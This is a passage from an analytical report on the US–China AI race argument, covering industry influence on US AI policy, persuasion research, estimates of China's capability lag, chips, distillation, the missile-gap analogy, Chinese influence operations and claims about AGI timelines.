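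Trump had set the plan's direction before companies sent in their comments. Three days after taking office, he signed an order that made American "dominance" in AI official policy and told his staff to write the plan within 180 days. Intelligence agencies also gave officials reasons for concern that did not come from industry. Their annual threat assessment in March 2025 judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The Chinese government had announced a similar goal in 2017.

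Trump's appointees are a more likely channel of industry influence than the advertisements. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan all came to the White House from technology companies or venture capital. Vice President JD Vance had worked for an investment firm run by Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Officials with this background would probably have written a similar plan even without the advertisements.

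Donations explain less of the change in Washington. Trump's inauguration fund raised a record $239 million, according to Transformer, and gifts from six technology companies, Sam Altman and Alex Karp made up about 3% of it. Those gifts may have bought goodwill, but so may gifts from many other donors.

### Federal pre-emption of state laws

Sponsors have advertised heavily for federal pre-emption but have won little in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill.

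The campaigns used the China argument throughout. Doug Kelly, the chief executive of the American Edge Project, warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked about beating China, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes. But senators still disagreed about state laws. Many, including Republicans, wanted to keep their own states' protections for children and musicians, and governors and attorneys general of both parties had lobbied them to do so.

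Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An order cannot override state law by itself, and the White House has not applied this one strictly. In May 2026 it let OpenAI pursue regulation at the state level, according to Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*.

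The administration was still pressing for a single national framework in spring 2026, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that by September some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay the recess until members passed AI safeguards. Congress had passed neither a national law nor the safeguards by the November elections.

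### The White House order of May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would limit the release of Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The White House drafted an order under which companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models up to 90 days before release. It invited chief executives to a signing on 21 May, but Trump cancelled it when some were already travelling.

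Trump gave the China argument as his reason for postponing the signing of an executive order on AI. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press).

Reports differ on who persuaded Trump not to sign the order. Politico reported that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, called him that morning and warned that the order would hurt America in its race with China. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called. Musk replied that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. All the accounts include the call from Sacks.

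Sacks also warned that companies would feel obliged to wait for the government's approval, that reviews could delay small updates and that a later president might use the system harshly. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which summarises the Post's account, adds that some officials cited China in favour of the order, saying that without reviews China could use newly released models against American infrastructure. Any of these arguments may have influenced Trump, so it is unclear how much concern about China affected his decision.

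Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The government would have 30 days to review each model instead of 90, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Companies had pushed for 14. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the new text nearly identical to the old one in most other respects.

Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) cites an Axios source who credits Sacks with the shorter review window, the voluntary framework and the wording that rules out mandatory licensing. The last two were already in the May draft, so anything he won after the cancelled ceremony was mainly the shorter window. The episode delayed the order by twelve days and cut the review period by two thirds. Sacks probably caused much of this policy change, given the sequence of events.

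He did not need an advertisement to reach the president, who took his call. Until two months earlier he had run AI policy from inside the White House. Semafor's sources say that the objectors succeeded because officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office already agreed with them. OpenAI supported the original order, so the objectors did not speak for the whole industry.

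AI executives had once told Washington that it must win the race with China, but by September Trump was using that argument against their companies' wishes. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower, coordinated pace of development, he refused on the grounds that America was competing with China for leadership (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

Personal access mattered again at the end of that month. Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the voluntary White House accord on AI safety at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it himself (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the signing but did not sign.

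### What research on persuasion suggests

Political scientists have found that advertising usually has small effects on voters. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined nine new field experiments with 40 existing ones in which campaigns had contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or at the door. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

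Voters in a general election have a party label to guide them, but Kalla and Broockman found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where the label doesn't help. That fits the approach of Leading the Future, which spent $27.38 million on the 2026 primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Neither party has an obvious position on technical questions such as chip exports, so officials may be easier to persuade on them than voters are on candidates. But officials also have specialist staff and hear from lobbyists on the other side.

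Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements on about 34,000 people in 59 experiments, most of which took place during the 2016 presidential campaign. They showed some people an advertisement and others an unrelated commercial. On average, a campaign advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 of a percentage point. The effect hardly varied with the message, the sponsor or the viewer. These results are a reasonable guide to the likely effect of the American Edge Project's television campaign, although viewers may hold weaker opinions about AI than about Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump.

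A newspaper ad aimed at officials is somewhat like the opinion pieces that Coppock, Ekins and Kirby studied in *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018). They recruited 3,567 people online and 2,169 professionals, including journalists, think-tank scholars and congressional staff. They gave some participants one of five published opinion pieces and compared their views with those of people who read nothing. The pieces shifted readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and much of the shift remained a month later. The professionals' views also shifted, though somewhat less than the general public's.

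The experiment is the best evidence that a company can change the minds of people in Washington by buying space in a newspaper. Mobil's eleven paragraphs of argument closely resembled the articles that participants read. Scale AI's one-sentence ad does not, although its QR code leads to a letter from Alexandr Wang that does. Participants read the articles because researchers asked them to, while a newspaper reader has to choose to scan the code. Even if a staff member's opinion shifts by half a point, the memo they write may not change.

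An experiment on officials would probably not settle the matter. Researchers need about 64 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, and about 6,400 to detect one a tenth as large, because the number rises with the square of the precision. Congress has 535 voting members. If an advertisement moved members as little as television advertisements move voters, the effect would be too small to measure, but it could still decide a close vote.

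Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki, Kimball and Leech studied real decisions instead of opinions in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They picked 98 issues at random from those that lobbyists were working on, interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for four years. Policy did not change at all on about 60% of the issues. The side with more money won only slightly more often than chance, partly because large companies usually faced opposition from other large companies or a government agency.

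The study began in 1999, before super PACs existed, but the pattern it found fits the fight over pre-emption well. Sponsors with ample funding wanted to change the law, faced substantial opposition and lost. The study applies less well to executive orders, which a president can change quickly.

### Public opinion and the 2026 midterms

Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI, while 12% think the United States is. People who think China is ahead are a receptive audience for advertisements about a race with China. The poll does not show where they got that belief, and DeepSeek's success received extensive news coverage that no American sponsor paid for.

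Worry about China has not made voters trust the AI industry. In the NBC exit poll on 3 November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their decision.

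Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival Public First both claimed success in the elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Spending divided by candidates | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

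Leading the Future's success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won without help. Several of its riskier candidates lost. Two linked groups spent between $4 million and $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost. Democrats did well across the country that night, which probably hurt these candidates more than their AI money did. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks had largely stopped backing candidates directly in most general elections.

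The clearest contest between the two networks was the June primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him, but he lost. But Leading the Future's victory also mobilised advocates of AI safety and led OpenAI employees to protest against Greg Brockman's donations. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

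Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thinks Leading the Future mainly wanted to frighten lawmakers away from regulating AI. Such a threat could work without changing any election result, and it would be hard to detect because nobody records the bills that members decide not to write. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members to be more afraid of voters who want safeguards than of the industry's money. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help.

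Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed may also disappoint it. The network spent more than $2 million to help elect Byron Donalds governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulation. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the network, pointed out after the vote that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Pre-emption would ordinarily need 60 votes too, and its supporters don't have them yet.

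## Checking the claims about China

In Pew's 2026 poll, three times as many Americans said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was. People who warn that China is winning rarely specify what it is winning. A country can lead in the quality of its best models, computing power, investment, everyday use or military use, and its government can be more or less determined to get ahead. American companies still make the best models and have far more chips and money, while Chinese companies do better at making models that are cheap to use. Much less is public about the two countries' military use of AI, and people disagree about what Beijing wants.

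### The best models

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, American companies have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to match the leading American scores, with a range of four to 14 months.

In the summer of 2026 many people thought China had closed the gap with the US. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a day later Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had "reset the AI race overnight". Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked K3 third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the conventional wisdom of a six- to eight-month lag no longer held,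 according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Kimi K3's results were uneven, however. It came first in a ranking of front-end code, the part of a website that visitors see, based on people's choices between different models' work. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its rating as 1,679 and Fable 5's as 1,631. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 48-point lead means that people would prefer Kimi's work about 57 times in 100. But Kimi solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testing bodies, put it well below the newest models at hacking tasks.

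By mid-September, new American models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Changes to the index account for a little of that gap. A Chinese model looks closest to its American rivals when it comes out, before American companies release their next models, and most headlines about the gap appear around then.

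Estimates of China's lag in months are steadier. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with leading American models. CAISI (2026) later judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, warned readers not to judge that model only by its strengths. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Two more estimates, from late 2026, appear in *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned about AI risk, and in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

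| Who | What they compared with the best American models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, July 2026 | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models, September 2026 | 4 |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models, late 2026 | 6.5 |
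| ChinaTalk | Best Chinese models, December 2026 | 7, or 9 counting unreleased models |

These estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk starts from Epoch's figure and adds two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The size of the gap also depends on how it is counted. Companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model usually scores somewhere between two American ones. If a Chinese model released in July beats an American model from December but loses to one from March, it is seven months behind when measured from the model it beats and four when measured from the model it loses to. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth curves to both countries' scores and measure the distance between the curves.

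The gap sounds much smaller as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% that spring. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3%. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points in November, 28% fewer than Fable 5.2's 65. A percentage depends on the scale of the test, and a small one doesn't mean the Chinese company is only weeks behind.

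Journalists also confuse the gap between China and America with the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months on hacking tasks. Both comparisons include open models from any country and leave China's closed models out of the open group. Because Chinese companies made many of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, the four-month figure may be a sign that China's gap with America narrowed during the year, but it doesn't measure that gap.

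The best single estimate of America's lead is six or seven months, and people on both sides of the policy argument accept something close to it. David Sacks, who used the race to argue against regulation, has put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. The estimate refutes the claim that China has already won, but it doesn't settle whether America can safely slow down.

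### Computing power and investment

America's lead in computing power is much larger. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the leading American AI companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Individual Chinese chips are also weaker. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision calculations per second as Nvidia's Rubin chip. Huawei compensates by linking many chips together, which uses more power. But China's chipmakers are growing fast. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that domestic chips had reached almost 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia had held 90% or more of that market before 2023. Chan's testimony,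 *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), also cites plans to raise China's output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. The plan may fall behind schedule because, without the best Western lithography machines, Chinese factories produce more defective chips and pay more for each working one.

America also seems to be ahead in spending. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and in early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion that year. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in Stanford's index, according to Caixin Global (2026). Private investment figures leave out state money, and China has a new $138 billion national fund for start-ups, with robotics among its main targets. Even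 so, that fund is smaller than what the four American companies planned to spend in three months.

Alexandr Wang was comparing governments when he claimed that Beijing outspends Washington tenfold on putting AI to use, so these figures neither confirm nor refute his claim. They do show why comparing government spending is a poor guide to who is ahead.

People who expect China to overtake America anyway often point to its electricity generation, which is about twice that of the United States. Chan counts a shortage of power for data centres among America's main weaknesses. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that power cannot replace missing chips. Both can be right, because American companies may run short of power while Chinese companies are short of chips.

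In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian also finds the case for a Chinese advantage in talent and data weak. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese companies train largely on the same internet as American ones, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and the big Chinese apps keep outsiders from accessing their content. She thinks Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

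### How China keeps up with fewer chips

Past improvements from added computing power suggest that America's sixteenfold advantage should give it a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to Chinese companies' distillation of American models, which it estimates saves them about 6.5 months, but there is little evidence for that estimate.

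The copying is well documented. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. That month Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to a single campaign by Alibaba, according to ChinaTalk. Several leading Chinese companies deny depending on distillation. Chan thinks it explains only part of their progress, since they have published real improvements, including designs that use only part of a model for each word.

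Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. That assumes China's speed doesn't depend on America's, but ChinaTalk argues that it does. If American companies kept each new model private for another six months, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy during that time, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

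The argument is plausible but has gaps. Chinese companies can already make progress on their own, and they are closest to American companies in writing software, the skill most useful for building the next model. American companies have also begun hiding their models' reasoning to make copying harder, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data available to copiers by 90–99%. If that holds, China will fall further behind whether or not America slows down.

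Some evidence from late 2026 supports the same conclusion. Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to grow to as much as nine months.

### Use across the economy

China's strongest claim to be ahead is in how widely its models are used. Chinese open-weight models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Airbnb, Coinbase and DoorDash all use Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek report.

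Price explains much of this. Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked without faults. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max built it for $4.08 and Kimi K3 for $11.91, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99. But OpenAI's cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost only $4.35, so Chinese models are no longer the only cheap ones. Ben Cera, whose San Francisco start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to a Chinese model, said he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

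Downloads are also a poor measure of income or regular use. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

Chan considers physical machines a Chinese strength, because robots share suppliers with electric cars and phones, which China already makes in huge numbers. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, but may struggle to build as many machines.

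If winning means that the world runs on your technology, as Sacks defines it, China is a serious competitor. This is a much stronger argument for American open-weight models than for repealing state safety laws, because repeal would do little to make American models cheaper to download.

### Military use

The public evidence is weakest on military use. CSET's finding that the US and Chinese armed forces spent about equally on AI rests on Chinese contracts from 2020. Chan cites many figures on chips and robots in his testimony but gives military use only one sentence, saying that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and attack.

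Tests of hacking ability offer a partial substitute, and in July 2026 American models did better on them. But a lead of a few months may not protect America for long. 80,000 Hours expects China to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos within months. An army could also gain more from putting last year's model into thousands of drones than from keeping this year's in a laboratory.

Nobody can tell from published figures whether China is winning a military AI race. That uncertainty is a fair reason for the Pentagon to study Chinese capabilities closely, but it doesn't support any particular number in a company's advertisement.

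### What the Chinese government wants

China's leaders do describe AI as a contest. China's 2017 AI plan called the technology a new focus of international competition. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that faster progress in AI would help China win the initiative in global technological competition. In their 2025 threat assessment, US intelligence agencies also judged that Beijing was aiming for first place in AI.

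Like OpenAI, some Chinese companies aim to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has named it as his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. A private company can build a dangerous or decisive technology that its government didn't plan, and the Chinese state could then take control of it. Someone who believes AGI is near should therefore worry about DeepSeek, whatever the official documents contain.

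Those documents mostly concern ordinary uses of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, covers industry, science, public services and government. It sets targets for the spread of AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it doesn't mention AGI. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries. He said China is running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and physical machines.

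Beijing's spending fits his account. The government has shown no public sign of pooling the country's scarce advanced chips for one giant project, which would be the obvious step for a state that wanted to reach AGI first. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and several start-ups each train their own models and compete for customers. China has a program that Chan likens to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to make chips without foreign suppliers. American officials can't dismiss that program, since an independent chip industry would remove the main limit on Chinese AI.

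The evidence on China's aims also has limits. Chinese plans are public documents and may leave out secret work. The Politburo once called for attention to AGI, in April 2023, although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. Chan attributes the emphasis on efficiency partly to a shortage of chips and money, so Chinese companies might build larger models if they had more of both.

Chan's reading is still better supported. China wants to lead in AI and is spending heavily to do so, but its government doesn't appear to be rushing to build superintelligence. Slogans in Washington usually blur these two goals. An advertisement can quote Beijing's real ambition for 2030 and leave readers believing that China has a secret project to build superintelligence.

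### Whether talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could make it one. If Washington says the US must dominate AI, Beijing has reason to fear what the US would do with that dominance, and speeds up its own work. Washington then treats the faster Chinese work as proof that it was right.

A simple game shows when this can happen. Suppose that each country can develop AI carefully or rush. Each scores 4 if both are careful and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it scores 3, because it wins but takes more risk, and the careful country scores 1. If China thinks there is a 40% chance that America will rush, being careful scores 2.8 on average and rushing scores 2.6, so China chooses to be careful. If American slogans raise China's estimate to 60%, being careful scores 2.2 and rushing scores 2.4, so China rushes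 even though the technology has not changed.

However, rushing alone may be worth far more than 3. If it is worth 5, each country does better by rushing no matter what the other does, and softer language makes no difference. People who think the first country to build AGI will dominate the world permanently are in effect assuming the higher number. Those who expect AI to spread gradually, with losers able to catch up, have more reason to worry about the slogans.

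China set out to lead the world in chips in 2014 and published its AI plan in 2017, well before American AI companies began to buy advertisements about the race. But Chan says American export controls greatly accelerated China's chip program by cutting Chinese companies off from foreign suppliers. Beijing seems to have reacted much more to Washington's actions than to American companies' advertisements. Officials defended the controls in the language of a race, though, and the advertisements make that language more familiar.

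Talk of a race can also make it harder to agree on when America has won. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be to slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she heard about implied that a larger lead was always better. A sponsor who wants fewer rules can use that argument however large the gap is.

### The missile gap

Sceptics often compare the AI race with the missile gap of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and many Americans concluded that the Soviets were also ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. (Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".) In August 1958 a US intelligence estimate warned that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy attacked the Republicans over the gap in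 his 1960 campaign.

The missile gap didn't exist. By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the official US estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25, and historians now put the true number at about four, less than a hundredth of the 500 forecast. The United States had dozens of missiles.

Some of the people who believed in the missile gap stood to benefit from it. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and Americans who wanted larger defense budgets had a reason to quote him. Advertising also played a part. Two days before he left office in January 1961, President Eisenhower complained to reporters that almost every magazine had a picture of a Titan or Atlas missile, no matter what it was advertising.

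The false belief in a missile gap also helped to create an arms race. Kennedy's administration went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defence secretary and still held the post, conceded that America would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviets also expanded their arsenal, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. They might have done so anyway after their retreat in the Cuban crisis of 1962.

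The comparison with the missile gap fails in an important way, because Soviet missiles were secret and most Chinese AI models aren't. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and test it. The tests show that China is a close second, whereas the Soviet Union was far behind in 1961. Intelligence analysts in 1958 were also guessing how many missiles a factory might make in future, but Chinese companies' current lag of months can be measured without a forecast.

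AI also has many civilian uses, so a country that overestimates its rival and invests too much in AI will still get something useful besides weapons. The parallel with 1958 is closer for the parts of Chinese AI that outsiders still can't see, such as military systems and plans for future chip production. As in 1958, a sponsor can choose the highest estimate and nobody can quickly prove it wrong.

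### The claim that critics repeat Chinese propaganda

Some supporters of the AI industry have gone further and accused its American critics of serving Beijing. Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, suggested that some opponents of his planned data centre in Utah had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Two political strategists he named denied this in a mocking video, according to Business News Orange County (2026). O'Leary later agreed to halve the project after objections from residents and requests from state lawmakers.

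The best evidence of Chinese interference is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), which describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company had banned. One group wrote posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs as an attempt to dominate technology, and had links to accounts that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

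The people behind the data-centre posts probably worked in the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). They wrote their ChatGPT prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans. They asked for comic strips about a power-grid operator's auctions, based on reporting in a genuine regional newspaper, and posted the results on X with links to real news stories. They also discussed how to build believable Facebook accounts, buy advertisements there and avoid detection.

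OpenAI is the only source for most of this, because only it can see what the users typed. It builds data centres, so it has an interest in making their opponents look suspect. But it also published findings that weaken the industry's accusation. It called the debate about data centres legitimate and said the public's concerns already existed. It also found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity, so the operation doesn't appear to have changed anyone's mind.

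The report therefore supports the claim that people in China tried to exploit an American argument. It gives no evidence that American critics took money, instructions or ideas from them. Instead, the Chinese accounts borrowed their material from American news. Voters in the 43 American cities that voted to restrict data centres in November had electricity bills and local planning disputes to consider, and no one has shown that they had seen the posts.

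Others used the findings anyway. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the report to fuel claims by Republicans and AI supporters that foreigners were meddling in the debate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the report echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry.

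The accusation of echoing Beijing would also apply to the companies that make it. China Daily, a state newspaper, has told its readers that China is closing the gap with America and that the gap is the smallest on record. American companies pay for advertisements with much the same message. That doesn't make them agents of Beijing, and a critic of data centres doesn't become one because a fake account on X agrees with her. To find out whether the claims are true, we can check hers against electricity prices and the companies' against test scores.

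## Weighing claims that superintelligence is near

Test scores can measure how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, but not how close either country is to superintelligence. This matters to the race argument because a lead of six or seven months is worth far more if superintelligence arrives in 2028 than in 2060. People in the AI industry have been giving Washington their timelines, or hinting at them, since at least 2017.

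### Altman's warning about a Chinese AGI project

In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the secret American program that built the atomic bomb. When the officials asked for evidence, one recalled, he answered, "I've heard things", and follow-up requests for proof reportedly produced nothing, according to Somatirtha in *Sam Altman’s AI Race Claim Sparks US Funding Controversy*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program.

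Both articles retell a New Yorker profile of Altman, which its reporters discussed on a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). The story therefore comes from a single profile, which relies on officials' memories of meetings almost nine years earlier. Altman may also have believed what he had heard. China did publish a national AI plan in the year of those meetings, but setting goals for 2030 is very different from running a crash program to build AGI.

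The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later formally recommended a US "Manhattan Project for AGI", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Nobody has shown that Altman's warning about a Chinese project led to the recommendation. But the lack of evidence for his claim matters, because an American project would be easier to justify if China already had one.

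In a 25-minute phone call a few days before the January 2025 inauguration, Altman told Donald Trump that the technology industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration, which ends in January 2029. The Japan Times (2025) attributes this to three people familiar with the call. At the time, Altman was preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the new government's plans for AI.

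On the day of the inauguration, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and he told excited fans to cut their expectations "100x" (Fortune, 2025). The post is compatible with what he told the president in private, since a company can be without AGI in 2025 and still expect it by 2029, but the public got a more cautious message than the president did.

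### Aschenbrenner's essay and his investment fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. Two months later he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. According to a commentary from Interactive Brokers, he argued that AI models could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. AI would then start to improve itself, sharply speeding up progress.

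The hedge fund Leopold Aschenbrenner built around this forecast raised $100 million and turned it into $40 billion, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* in the Hindustan Times. Other reports put the peak at $45 billion.

In July 2026 Aschenbrenner's fund almost collapsed. It had borrowed heavily to buy shares in memory-chip and data-centre companies, and when those shares fell, its banks demanded more collateral. He had to sell, which pushed prices down further. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund kept its stake in Anthropic and survived with about $10 billion.

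This loss is poor evidence against his timeline. He lost money because he had borrowed so much that he couldn't wait for prices to recover, as The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* also points out. His earlier profits are poor evidence for his timeline too, because they show only that companies spent enormous sums on chips and data centres, as he had predicted. Companies would do that for any AI they expected to be very profitable, whether or not it would lead to superintelligence.

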